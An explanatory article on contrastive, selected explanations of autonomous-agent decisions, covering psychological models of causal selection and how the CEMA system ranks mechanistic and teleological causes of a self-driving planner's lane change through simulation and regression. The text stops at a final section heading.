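# Contrastive explanations of agent decisions from ranked causes, and the question loops that fit them to users

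## What are contrastive, selected and social explanations?

A contrastive explanation is an account of why one thing happened rather than another. The idea comes from philosophy and psychology. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, have applied it to autonomous agents. These are programs that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions, such as robots, planners and self-driving cars. Any decision by such an agent has many causes, but a person who asks about it usually wants one or two of them, chosen to fit the question, and a chance to ask again if the answer does not help.

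*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name social explainable AI for work that draws on philosophy and the social sciences to meet these expectations, and illustrates it with a traffic scene. A self-driving car is heading straight on through a junction when another car cuts in front of it and begins to slow down to turn right. The self-driving car moves into the left lane, and a passenger asks why. The system answers that changing lanes shortens the time to the destination. The passenger then asks why changing lanes was faster, and the system answers that the other car is slower and is decelerating.

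### Facts, foils and counterfactuals

The passenger's question contains a fact, the lane change, and a foil, the alternative that the passenger has in mind but that did not happen. The foil may be unstated. A question of the form "why the fact rather than the foil?" is a contrastive question. The terms "fact" and "foil" come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) adopts them in a review of how people explain things to one another.

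Suppose the passenger means "why change lanes rather than go straight?" Then the slow, braking car is a good answer, since staying behind it would mean a later arrival. But the passenger may have already noticed the slow car and expected the self-driving car to overtake it later. Their question is then "why change lanes now rather than later?", which concerns the same event and causes but has a different foil. The other car's slowness doesn't answer this question, because it explains the foil, overtaking later, as well as the fact, overtaking now. The passenger needs a reason for moving out now rather than in five seconds. The reason might be that the car ahead is already braking, so waiting would force the self-driving car to brake behind it first.

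*Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) gives the example of Mr Jones, who opened a window because he was hot. That explanation does not help someone who expected him to turn on the air conditioner, since heat is a reason for doing either. Nor does it help someone who wonders why Ms Smith, who was sitting closer, did not open the window, since his being hot did not cause her to leave it closed.

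Contrasts differ in what they hold fixed. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who separate contrasts between two properties of one object (the car changed lanes rather than braking), between two objects (this car changed lanes while the one behind it did not), and between two times (the car kept its lane a moment ago and leaves it now). Van Bouwel and Weber also think that some why-questions have no foil. People ask these "plain fact" questions mostly out of curiosity, and a proper answer has to trace an unbroken chain of causes. Most researchers in the area disagree and treat every why-question as contrastive, with a foil that the listener often has to infer. The dispute hardly matters for a surprised passenger, because whatever the passenger expected instead is the foil.

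A foil is a different outcome, such as the car going straight. A counterfactual, in the sense that matters for finding causes, instead supposes a change to a possible cause, to test whether the original outcome would still have happened. In this scene, if the other car had never cut in, the lane change would not have happened. Asked about this case, the system of Gyevnar and colleagues answers that the car would have gone straight.

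### Four requirements, and where they come from

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Miller and colleagues found some evidence for this in the reading list of a 2017 workshop. Of the 17 papers on the list that were about explainable AI, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain, and only one derived its method from such research. They present this smaller survey as an illustration, which is fair for so short a list.

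The developers of CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), the system behind the lane-change scene, took four requirements from Miller's review: explanations for non-experts should be causal, contrastive, selected and conversational. Miller's own four findings differ slightly: explanations are contrastive, people select them in a biased manner, "probabilities probably don't matter", and explanations are social.

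"Causal" is thus a reasonable rewording of the finding about probabilities. Miller claims that citing a statistical relationship satisfies people less than citing a cause, and he restates the finding in those terms in his conclusion. He does not deny that likelihood matters to whether an explanation is true. "Conversational" is a little narrower than "social". Miller uses "social" to mean that an explanation transfers knowledge, and that the explainer shapes it by what they believe the other person believes. He adds that this need not involve natural language, so a diagram that a user can click on might qualify. The main text of the final CEMA paper, from 2024, no longer lists the four requirements, but it still calls for causal explanations and a conversational process.

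A causal answer requires a procedure for finding what caused the decision. Miller imagines a student who asks why they got only 50% on an exam. Being told that most students scored around 50% will not satisfy them. A reason why most students did badly is better, and a reason for this student's own mark is better still. If the passenger were told only that cars usually overtake in this situation, they would likewise not learn what caused this car to overtake.

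To give a contrastive explanation, a system has to represent both the fact and the foil and cite what differs between them. Miller complains that most existing work stopped at contrastive questions and did not go on to contrastive explanations. He points out that giving two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, misses the chance to explain less. In his example of a program that classifies images of small creatures, six legs are enough to explain why an image got the label "beetle" rather than "spider", and the answer can leave out eyes, wings and stingers.

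Selection is necessary because even simple events have many causes. Miller mentions a causal diagram of a fatal road accident that has over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant, even though the story it was drawn from is only a few paragraphs long. People explaining the accident cite a handful of these causes. Psychologists have models of how people choose which ones to cite, and a system that does the same needs a ranking of causes and a point at which to stop. Miller insists that extracting and displaying the whole causal chain is causal attribution, which may be only the easier part of explaining.

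The passenger's second question in the scene makes sense only as a reply to the first answer, so a system that can handle it must at least keep a record of what it has told the user. Ideally, it would also estimate what the user knows and have something to offer when the user does not accept the explanation.

All this evidence concerns people explaining things to people. Miller argues that it also applies to artificial agents because people ascribe human-like traits to them and so will expect the same kind of explanation. That is plausible for a talking car, but it remains an assumption until someone tests the resulting explanations on users.

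### Causes, aims and the models behind them

The system in the scene gave the passenger two sorts of cause. The other car being slower and decelerating is a mechanistic cause, something in the situation that led to the decision. Arriving sooner is a teleological cause, the aim of the decision. The distinction goes back to Aristotle, and Miller illustrates it with a pen, which contains ink because someone filled it (mechanistic) or because pens are for writing (teleological). Aristotle had two further modes, the material something is made of and the form that makes it the kind of thing it is, but Gyevnar and colleagues leave these out because both stay constant in the systems they study. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) gives the teleological example of Mary, who opened the fridge to get some milk, and suggests that such explanations may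 work especially well for a machine that users already regard as having goals. The passenger needs both causes to understand the lane change, because the braking car explains why changing lanes would save time and the aim of arriving sooner explains why that car's speed mattered.

One way to find mechanistic causes is to write down what depends on what. A structural causal model does this with exogenous variables, which depend on factors outside the model, and endogenous variables, each of which has a function that computes its value from other variables. A toy model of the lane change might have three endogenous variables, each true or false: B, the other car brakes; L, the left lane is free; and C, the self-driving car changes lanes. The other driver's plans and the rest of the traffic are exogenous and determine B and L. The function for the lane change is C = (B and L).

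Miller recommends a definition of cause for such models by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, something is an actual cause of an event if

- the cause and the event both occurred,
- the event would not have occurred had the variables in the cause taken some other values, and
- the cause contains nothing irrelevant.

In the scene, B, L and C are all true. Setting B to false makes C false, so the braking is a cause. Setting L to false also makes C false, so the free lane is a cause too. "B and L" together fails the last condition, because changing either one would have been enough. The model therefore yields two causes, and the definition gives no way to choose between them, although most passengers would presumably want to hear only about the braking.

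Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that it is hard to build a model of real traffic that includes all the states, actions and rewards that matter and that an end user can still interpret. The model may grow too large to compute with, and the system may have to rebuild it often because traffic keeps changing. According to them, earlier work had applied structural causal models only to simpler systems with a single agent.

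The alternative is to simulate the agents. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action given what it has observed so far, often with some randomness. Its reward is a score for how well events turned out, which can have several components. For the self-driving car, these are the time to the destination, forward and sideways acceleration, collisions, and whether it reached the goal. If the components stay separate, we can explain a decision by the one that made the difference ("it takes less time"), which a single total would hide. A forward simulator is a model that takes the history up to some moment and samples a possible continuation for everyone on the road from p(future states | states so far). If we run it a hundred times from a moment before the lane change, the car changes lanes in only some of the runs. CEMA ranks causes by looking at what else differs between those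 runs and the rest.

### Relevance and intelligibility

Much of explainable AI reports only numbers. A common method fits a simple linear model to a complicated one and gives a single importance weight for each input feature. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such models to scientific approximations like Newtonian physics, which are useful to experts who know where they break down but liable to mislead a lay person who takes them for an account of how the system works. The paper uses an example from Miller to show the problem. Someone believes that an animal with six legs and four wings is a bee. If they hear that it has three wings, they will probably still think it is a bee that lost a wing. If it has two, they may decide that it is a fly. So the importance of wings depends on the size of the change. The features also depend on one another,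 since the same person will accept "spider" only for a creature with eight legs and no wings, and there is no obvious way to divide that condition into separate weights for legs and wings.

A passenger also can't tell from a large weight on "relative speed" whether speed was a reason to change lanes rather than brake, or to change lanes now rather than later. Gyevnar and colleagues hold that purely numerical explanations are of little use to non-experts, who lack the knowledge to understand a system's internal representations. They do not test this, and the case that Mittelstadt and colleagues make is also conceptual. The objection is to giving users only numbers, not to computing weights. CEMA computes weights to rank causes, then turns the leading causes into English sentences.

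Two terms, "relevant" and "intelligible", help describe what the numbers lack. An answer is relevant if it addresses what puzzled the user. Miller takes this idea from the psychologist Denis Hilton, for whom explaining means resolving a puzzle in someone's mind by closing a gap in their knowledge. An answer is intelligible if the user can follow it. An answer can have one of these properties without the other. "The other car is slower than us" is intelligible but irrelevant to a passenger who wants to know why the car did not wait. A table of weights may include the factor that the passenger is missing and still be unintelligible to them.

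An answer can also be relevant and easy to understand but still false. Miller allows that a less likely explanation might sometimes be better if it is more convincing and the aim is to get the listener to act in some positive way. A passenger who relied on a false answer would misunderstand how the car drives, so the cited causes need a separate check for accuracy.

Adding true but irrelevant facts to an answer can dilute the relevant ones. Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, who asked people to predict the grades of a student called David. Some participants learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also received irrelevant facts about him, and they made less extreme predictions, expecting higher grades if he studied 3 hours and lower grades if he studied 31. In a later study, the effect disappeared when the experimenters told participants that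 the information was chosen at random, which suggests that people normally assume that what they are told is relevant. A passenger who hears six causes for a lane change may well assume that all six are relevant.

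## How do people pick a few causes out of many?

A camper drops a lit match and a forest burns down. The fire needed oxygen as much as it needed the match, yet people say the match caused it and treat the oxygen as a mere "enabling condition" (Quillien, 2020). Knowing exactly how matches, oxygen and dry wood combine doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to name one rather than another. The Halpern-Pearl definition also gave no reason to choose in the lane-change scene, where it counted both the braking car and the free lane as causes.

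"The problem of causal selection", a 1988 essay by Germund Hesslow in a book that Denis Hilton edited, is the classic statement of the problem. Hesslow argued that the cause people pick depends on what they compare the event with. If a match starts a forest fire, people who compare the fire with the same forest on an ordinary day pick the match, because the oxygen was there on both days. Hilton and Ben Slugoski had proposed in 1986 that people compare an event with the normal case and cite whatever was abnormal. On this view, even a bare "why did the forest burn?" has an implied alternative, or foil, in which the forest doesn't burn, as usual.

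But people do not always cite the abnormal cause. Suppose a faulty computer deletes some emails whenever anyone logs in, and two employees log in at the same moment, one with permission and one without. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) found that people see the employee who had permission as more of a cause. The two cases differ in that the fire needed both of its causes, while either login was enough to delete the emails. Psychologists call the preference for abnormal causes "abnormal inflation" and the preference for normal ones "abnormal deflation". "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what people ought to do.

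### The Counterfactual Effect Size Model

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, explain both patterns with one procedure. They combine Quillien's earlier model of causal judgment, the Counterfactual Effect Size Model, with an existing account of which alternatives people imagine. To judge how far C caused E, people behave as if they did the following:

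1. They imagine many ways the situation could have gone. For each exogenous variable, they keep its actual value with probability s and otherwise redraw it from its usual probabilities.
2. They work out whether E happens in each imagined world.
3. They work out how much switching C on or off would change E in each world, and take the average.
4. They multiply this average by the standard deviation of C divided by that of E, which makes it a standardized effect size.

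The first step means that people imagine a value x with probability

s·δ(x) + (1 − s)·P(x)

where P(x) is how likely x was beforehand, and δ(x) is 1 if x actually happened and 0 if it did not. The parameter s, called stability, keeps the imagined worlds close to the actual one. If someone draws a green ball from a box in which one ball in ten is green, then with s = 0.5 people imagine green 55% of the time. With s = 0 they ignore what happened, and with s = 1 they only replay it.

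When nothing influences both C and E, and E does not influence C, the last step gives the correlation between C and E across the imagined worlds. Oxygen gets a low score because it is present in nearly all of those worlds, including the many without a fire. Quillien and Lucas think this scoring is useful because a cause with a high score would probably bring about the outcome again in slightly different circumstances.

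Suppose two independent causes both happened, A with a prior probability of 0.1 and B with 0.9, and the outcome needs both. With s set to 0, the outcome occurs in 9% of the imagined worlds, so its standard deviation is √(0.09 × 0.91), or about 0.286. A and B each have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Switching A on or off changes the outcome only in the 90% of worlds where B is present, so A scores 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.286, or about 0.94. Switching B changes the outcome only in the 10% of worlds where A is present, so B scores about 0.10.

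If either cause suffices, A matters only where B is absent and B matters only where A is absent. Those are 10% and 90% of the worlds. The outcome now occurs 91% of the time, which gives the same standard deviation as before, so the two scores swap. Anchoring the worlds to what happened changes the numbers but not the order:

| Structure | Cause | Share of worlds where it matters (s = 0) | Correlation, s = 0 | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
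|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | A (rare) | 90% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Both needed | B (common) | 10% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Either suffices | A (rare) | 10% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Either suffices | B (common) | 90% | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Morris and colleagues (2019) varied the probabilities of two events that led to an outcome. When the outcome needed both events, participants rated an event as more of a cause if it was unlikely and the other was likely. When either event was enough, they rated an event as more of a cause if it was likely and the other was unlikely.

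### The necessity-sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues have a different account of the same data. In their model, people ask whether C was necessary for E on this occasion and whether it is generally sufficient for E, and then take a weighted average:

strength of C = (1 − p)·necessity + p·sufficiency

Here p is the probability that people imagine C happening. Necessity is 1 if removing C from the actual situation would have prevented E, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that adding C would produce E in a world with neither. In the worked example, when the outcome needs both causes, the rare one scores 0.99 and the common one 0.19. When either cause suffices, neither was necessary, and the rare one scores 0.10 and the common one 0.90. The effect size model ranks the causes in the same order.

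The formula also implies that if an outcome needs two factors, A and B, the normality of B affects judgments about A more when A is normal. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) found an interaction of this kind for moral norms, with 1,000 participants, and for norms of proper functioning, with 3,000.

When Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine older studies, both models fitted well, as did a version of their own model with s = 0. To distinguish the three, they designed games of chance in which participants watched a fictional player win and rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that the player won because of a given event.

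In Study 1, the player drew one ball from each of four urns and needed three coloured balls to win. In two urns, one ball in ten was coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten were. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. In that case the necessity-sufficiency model favours the likely draws, while the effect size model favours the unlikely ones because winning depends more on them. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws higher, at 6.45 against 5.35.

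Study 2 used three urns, with chances of 5%, 50% and 95%, and the player needed two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, participants rated the 50% urn highest (6.57, against 5.67 for the 5% urn and 5.20 for the 95% urn), so they were not simply drawn to extreme probabilities. The result also counts against the necessity-sufficiency model, which predicted the highest rating for the 95% urn. A second group saw the 95% urn fail while the other two succeeded, and rated the 5% urn above the 50% urn (7.44 against 6.42). The rules and odds were the same for both groups, so the reversal must come from what happened in the round they watched.

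Study 3 tested the anchoring with two colours of ball, and Study 4 used videos of a pinball-like game in which a top flipper sent the ball to one of two lower flippers, which sent it into a bucket. Participants gave the top flipper much less credit when the lower flipper that the ball never reached was also pointing at a bucket than when it was not (4.95 against 7.11), because the player would have won either way. Theories that treat causation as a transfer of force do not easily explain this result, since that lower flipper never touched the ball.

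The correlations between each model and the average ratings were as follows:

| Study | Participants | Averages compared | Effect size model | Necessity-sufficiency | Effect size, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 542 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 545 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 357 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

These numbers come from very few data points. The 0.80 in Study 3 is not statistically significant, and the two main models fit the individual ratings from that study almost equally well. Quillien and Lucas also chose s = 0.73 because it fitted these same three studies best. They tested only one version of the necessity-sufficiency model, using definitions of necessity and sufficiency that Icard and colleagues had offered as suggestions. The evidence is therefore stronger for anchoring than for choosing correlation over necessity and sufficiency. The effect size model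 fails in all three studies without anchoring, whereas the necessity-sufficiency model beats it in only one.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues tested a case that philosophers often use against counterfactual theories. Mike knocks a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, but Peter pushes Jack out of the way and the bottle spills. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people mostly see Mike as the cause. On both models, Peter makes a difference only in worlds where Jack would have caught the bottle, so people should see Peter as more of a cause if Jack was likely to catch it. Among 626 participants, agreement that Mike caused the spill was 0.27 higher than agreement that Peter did, on a scale from 0 to 1, when Jack was slow and badly placed. The difference was only 0.09 when Jack was a skilled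 juggler within easy reach. These results favoured the effect size model only slightly. A second experiment, with about 2,000 people and five new stories, supported the prediction on average, but results varied a good deal between stories.

The model does worse when people don't know everything that happened. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), Droop, Quillien and Bramley gave 284 participants stories such as one about a cookery contest, in which a chef passes if the judges like either of two dishes. Participants knew which dishes the chef had finished but not which the judges liked, and they had to pick one explanation of the result. Among the causes they could observe, they still preferred the rare one. But they picked an unobserved event 61% of the time, more than the model predicted. The full model's predictions correlated with their choices at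 0.74, and removing its causal selection component raised the correlation to 0.78. This was partly because the full model also made wrong predictions in many cases where the outcome did not happen.

*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) taught 47 students about four hormones in mice that usually, but not always, cause one another. The effect size model with anchoring had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average selection ratings, but only 0.73 with individual students' ratings. The typical student's s was about 0.26, far below the 0.73 from the urn games, and a model that ignored what had actually happened best described a fifth of the students. These results suggest that no single value of s will match what every user finds natural. They do not help to choose between correlation and the necessity-sufficiency formula, because all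 the models computed selection ratings from correlations.

### Choosing causes for a listener

People may choose which causes to mention based on what a listener can infer from them. For example, if someone knows that a fire needs both a spark and oxygen and hears that it started "because of the oxygen", they will probably conclude that oxygen was not normally there. In *Inference from explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) found that participants who knew the causal structure used an explanation to infer whether the cited cause was normal, and those who knew whether the cause was normal inferred the structure. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to guess the hidden rule of an urn game. Those who also received causal selection judgments about the outcomes came closer to the rule than those who only saw the draws or who received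 other statements about which causes were relevant.

In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard go further and derive the effects of norms on causal judgment from general principles of conversation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) likewise assumes only that "because" communicates some kind of dependence, and argues that several familiar features of explanation follow when a speaker is trying to inform a listener. If that is right, the correlation might describe which causes people choose even though people don't compute it. Droop and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results, that citing an event the speaker had to infer spares the listener from having to infer it.

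The two views are partly compatible. A listener can only infer that a cause was unusual if speakers choose causes in some regular way, and the effect size model could describe that regularity. The views conflict when listeners know different things, because the model gives a cause the same score for every listener, while a speaker who wants to be informative would leave out causes the listener already knows. A system like CEMA, which ranks causes by a version of the effect size, would need something besides the ranking to leave those causes out.

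### Causes that work together

Quillien and Lucas's model scores one variable at a time, but people also say things like "the forest burned because of the match and the drought". Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2024), in *Plural causes*, argue that earlier research on selection assumed that only single variables could be candidates. In two experiments, they found that people made systematic judgments about combinations, and they show that the existing counterfactual models can predict these judgments if they are extended to score combinations too.

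The score of a combination does not follow from the scores of its parts. In the three-urn game, with all three draws successful and s = 0.73, the single draws score 0.46 for the 50% urn, 0.33 for the 5% urn and 0.19 for the 95% urn. A pair of draws can also be treated as one event, which happens when both balls are coloured. The 50% and 95% urns together then score 0.49, while the 50% and 5% urns score only 0.27, because in many of the imagined worlds the player wins without the unlikely ball. An explainer that picked the two highest-scoring single causes would therefore name the 50% and 5% urns and miss the pair that the extended model ranks highest.

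## How can a system rank the causes of an agent's decision?

CEMA ranks causes much as people do according to the Counterfactual Effect Size Model, but it uses a simulator where people use imagination. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described an early version, and the final version came out at a conference in May 2024. The system goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates many ways events could have continued, and checks what tends to accompany the decision across those simulations.

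### What CEMA needs

The ego agent is the agent whose decision the user asks about, such as the self-driving car in the lane-change scene. The queried action is the action, or sequence of actions, that the question refers to, here the lane change. CEMA relies on a separate component to extract the queried action from the user's words.

The main requirement is a forward simulator. Many planners already contain one because they have to predict the outcome of each option.

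The designers also have to supply a function that turns a stretch of a simulated run into features. A feature is a property of the run that a user can understand, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates". CEMA works regardless of what the features mean, so they can be as fine as a change in acceleration or as broad as a right turn. But it can cite only these features as mechanistic causes, so if the designers leave out pedestrians, its explanations won't mention them. The ego agent's reward must also be a vector of named components, because CEMA presents the components that a decision changed as the aims behind it.

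Gyevnar and colleagues' CEMA relies on a simulator to capture the dependencies between cars and measures only their results. It therefore does not need a structural causal model or any other fixed causal graph, which would soon be out of date in real traffic. If one car's braking makes a lane change more likely, lane changes will occur more often in the runs where that car brakes, even if no one wrote a rule connecting the two.

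### Simulating the alternatives

Let u be the time at which the queried action starts. The first of CEMA's two algorithms has these steps:

1. Pick a time τ, no later than u, and delete everything that happened after it, including the queried action.
2. Run the simulator forward from τ, K times over.
3. For each run, record the sequence of states, the ego agent's reward vector r, and a number y, which is 1 if the queried action occurs in that run and 0 if it does not.

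The choice of τ decides which events can count as mechanistic causes. Everything before τ is identical in all K runs, so comparing the runs cannot reveal whether it mattered. If τ were the moment when the self-driving car began to change lanes, the other car would already have cut in front of it in every run, and cutting in could never appear as a cause. But τ can also be too early. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that if the simulation started at the beginning of the trip, CEMA might find that switching on the engine caused the lane change, which is true but useless to a passenger.

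CEMA has no counterpart to the stability parameter s in Quillien and Lucas's model. Its simulated worlds stay close to the actual one because they share its history up to τ, but they can diverge from it after that.

### Ranking mechanistic causes

CEMA's second algorithm ranks mechanistic and teleological causes separately. For mechanistic causes, it measures how well the behaviour of the other agents predicts y.

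Suppose CEMA simulates the lane-change scene 100 times. Vehicle 1, the car that cut in, brakes in 60 of the runs, and the ego car changes lanes in 54 of these. In the other 40 runs vehicle 1 doesn't brake, and the ego car changes lanes in only 6.

| | Ego changes lanes (y = 1) | Ego does not (y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 brakes | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Vehicle 1 does not brake | 6 | 34 | 40 |
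| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The correlation between braking and the lane change is

(54 × 34 − 6 × 6) / √(60 × 40 × 60 × 40) = 1800 / 2400 = 0.75

A feature that is equally common in both outcomes has a correlation of 0 with the lane change, so CEMA need not mention it. For example, this would be true of vehicle 3's acceleration if that vehicle, far behind, accelerated in 30 of the 60 runs with a lane change and in 20 of the 40 without.

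Gyevnar and colleagues describe this step as correlating features with the action, but the algorithm actually fits a classifier, a model that predicts y from all the features together, and scores each feature by its importance to the prediction. In the driving version the classifier is a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the lane change, and each x is 1 if a feature is present in the run and 0 if it is absent. The weights w give the ranking, with the largest first. If braking is the only feature, its weight is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The odds of a lane change are 54 to 6, or 9, when vehicle 1 brakes, and 6 to 34, or about 0.18, when it does not. The odds ratio is therefore 51, and the weight is about 3.9. The evenly spread feature again scores 0. A feature that makes the lane change less likely, such as vehicle 1 speeding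 away, would get a negative weight.

With several features, the regression can give a different ranking from the correlations. For example, vehicle 2 might drive behind vehicle 1 and tend to brake when vehicle 1 does, but have no effect of its own on the ego car. Suppose it brakes in 50 of the 60 runs where vehicle 1 brakes and in 20 of the other 40. The lane change follows in 45 of those 50 runs and in 3 of those 20, the same proportions as before (90% and 15%). Vehicle 2's braking still has a correlation of about 0.27 with the lane change because it accompanies vehicle 1's, but its weight is 0 in a regression that includes both cars. An explainer that used correlations alone might tell the passenger that vehicle 2's braking was a cause, although it had no effect on the decision.

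Gyevnar and colleagues use regularised regression, which penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a feature present in every run with the action and absent from all others would get a weight that grew without limit. The penalty would pull the 3.9 in the example closer to zero.

### Why CEMA cuts the runs into slices

A feature summarises a stretch of time, and the same behaviour can have opposite effects at different moments. In the lane-change scene, vehicle 1 is at first faster than the ego car, which lets it cut in, and later slower. If it is 2 metres per second faster for three seconds and then 2 metres per second slower for three more, its average relative speed is zero. The matching feature for the whole run would be "same speed as ego", which hides both the overtaking and the slowing down.

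CEMA therefore cuts each run into slices, computes the features for each slice and fits a separate classifier to each. The driving version uses two slices, one from τ to u and the other from u to the end of the run. In the first slice of the lane-change scene, before the lane change, Gyevnar and colleagues found that the important cause was a faster vehicle cutting in. In the second, during and after the lane change, the important cause was that this vehicle was slower than the ego car and was decelerating to turn right.

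The second slice starts when the lane change does, so some of vehicle 1's braking in it happens after the ego car has started moving over. This later braking can still explain the decision because the ego car plans ahead and changes lanes in response to what it expects vehicle 1 to do. Strictly speaking, the cause is the prediction that vehicle 1 will brake. CEMA shortens this to "vehicle 1 will be slower than us", which is probably what a human driver would say too.

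### Ranking teleological causes

For teleological causes, the algorithm turns the comparison around and measures what the action does to the rewards. It splits the runs into those with the queried action and those without, and subtracts the mean reward vector of the second group from that of the first:

Δ = E[r | y = 1] − E[r | y = 0]

It then orders the components of Δ by absolute size. Suppose the ego car takes an average of 12 seconds to reach its destination in the runs with the lane change and 17 seconds in the runs without it. The difference in time to goal is −5 seconds, and if no run in either group contains a collision, the difference for collisions is 0. Time to goal therefore ranks first, and the passenger hears that the lane change decreases the time to reach the goal.

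Because CEMA orders causes by absolute size, it ranks an action's drawbacks as well as its benefits. If the lane change had added 5 seconds, time to goal would be just as high on the list, and the system would use the sign to present it as an increase. Ordering by absolute size also makes the ranking depend on how the reward expresses each component, because a difference of 5 in seconds is 5,000 in milliseconds.

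Gyevnar and colleagues model this subtraction on the average treatment effect, which researchers use in randomised trials to compare treated and untreated people. But the ego car does not choose its lane at random, so traffic may also differ between the two groups of runs.

The driving version simulates a separate set of runs for this ranking. For teleological causes, τ equals u, so the runs begin when the lane change does. The planner chooses actions by the rewards it expects from that moment on, so those rewards show the action's purpose. For mechanistic causes, τ must be earlier to give the other cars time to behave differently before the ego car acts. CEMA sets τ to the start of the ego car's previous manoeuvre, but keeps it between 2 and 5 seconds before u. The lower limit is there because the car replans every 2 seconds, and the upper limit because CEMA discards states more than 5 seconds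 from the present as irrelevant. These values suit scenes that last a few seconds. For other settings, Gyevnar and colleagues suggest choosing τ by clustering or by detecting abrupt changes in behaviour.

### The driving version

In the driving version, CEMA explains the decisions of a planner called IGP2 (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020, *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*). IGP2 assumes that each vehicle wants to reach one of a few possible goals, such as the end of a visible road, and gets there by combining manoeuvres from a fixed list: following a lane, changing lanes, turning, giving way and stopping. It chains these manoeuvres into sequences called macro actions. "Exit right", for example, consists of following the lane to the exit, giving way and turning right.

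IGP2 predicts what another vehicle will do by inferring its goal from its behaviour. For each possible goal, it compares the reward r̂ of the best route from the vehicle's starting point with the reward r̄ of the route the vehicle has actually driven so far plus the best continuation. The likelihood of the observed driving given that goal is exp(r̄ − r̂). This is close to 1 if the vehicle has driven efficiently towards the goal, and lower if it has taken a detour.

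Suppose vehicle 1 moves into the right lane before a junction. If its goal is to turn right, the lane change has not reduced its reward, and the likelihood is exp(0) = 1. If its goal is to go straight on, the unnecessary lane change has reduced its reward by, say, 2 units, and the likelihood is exp(−2), or about 0.14. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that it will turn right is now 1/1.14, or about 88%. A car has to slow down to turn, so IGP2 now predicts that vehicle 1 will brake.

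IGP2 then plans for the ego car with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. Each trial draws a goal and a trajectory for every other vehicle from the predictions, simulates a sequence of macro actions for the ego car, and uses the reward to update its estimates of how good those actions are. In the 2020 experiments, Albrecht and colleagues ran 30 trials per second of driving, with up to five macro actions each.

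Predicting goals lets the car drive less cautiously. In one scenario, the ego car has to turn right at a junction while another car on the main road has stopped to let oncoming traffic pass before it turns. IGP2 infers that the other car will stay stopped, so it enters the road. It took 7.24 seconds on average to complete the scenario, compared with 12.89 seconds for a planner that always waits for the main road to clear. A passenger who has not noticed why the other car stopped may well want an explanation.

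CEMA's forward simulator uses the same IGP2 predictions. In each simulated run, the other vehicles follow goals and trajectories drawn from these predictions. The ego car follows one of the trajectories that the tree search generated, and it is more likely to follow one that the search chose more often when the other vehicles moved that way. Gyevnar and colleagues set K, the number of runs, to 100, which they thought enough for a diverse set because IGP2 predicts at most three trajectories per vehicle.

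Even 100 runs may contain too little variety if IGP2 is nearly certain what a vehicle will do. If vehicle 1 turned right in every run, CEMA could not learn what would follow if it went straight. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore smooth the predictions. If a vehicle has d options and IGP2 gives option i a probability of θᵢ, CEMA instead uses

φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

with α set to 0.1. For a vehicle with three options, probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 become about 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08. An option that IGP2 had ruled out now turns up in about 8 runs out of 100. CEMA thus deliberately simulates some events more often than the planner expects them, in order to have something to compare with.

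All the features of the driving version are binary:

| Feature | How CEMA computes it for each slice | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Average acceleration, compared with a small threshold | Accelerates, decelerates, maintains velocity |
| Relative speed | Average speed minus the ego car's, compared with a small threshold | Faster than ego, slower than ego, same speed |
| Stop | Average speed close to zero | Stops or does not |
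| Manoeuvre | The manoeuvre that takes up the most time | One yes-or-no feature per manoeuvre |
| Macro action | The macro action that takes up the most time | One yes-or-no feature per macro action |

Every feature is either 0 or 1, so the weights, unlike the reward differences, do not depend on units. A regression on raw measurements would give speed a smaller weight in kilometres per hour than in metres per second. Gyevnar and colleagues also tried SHAP, a popular method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs, and got the same order of features. They kept logistic regression because it is simpler and faster.

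### The method that CEMA replaced

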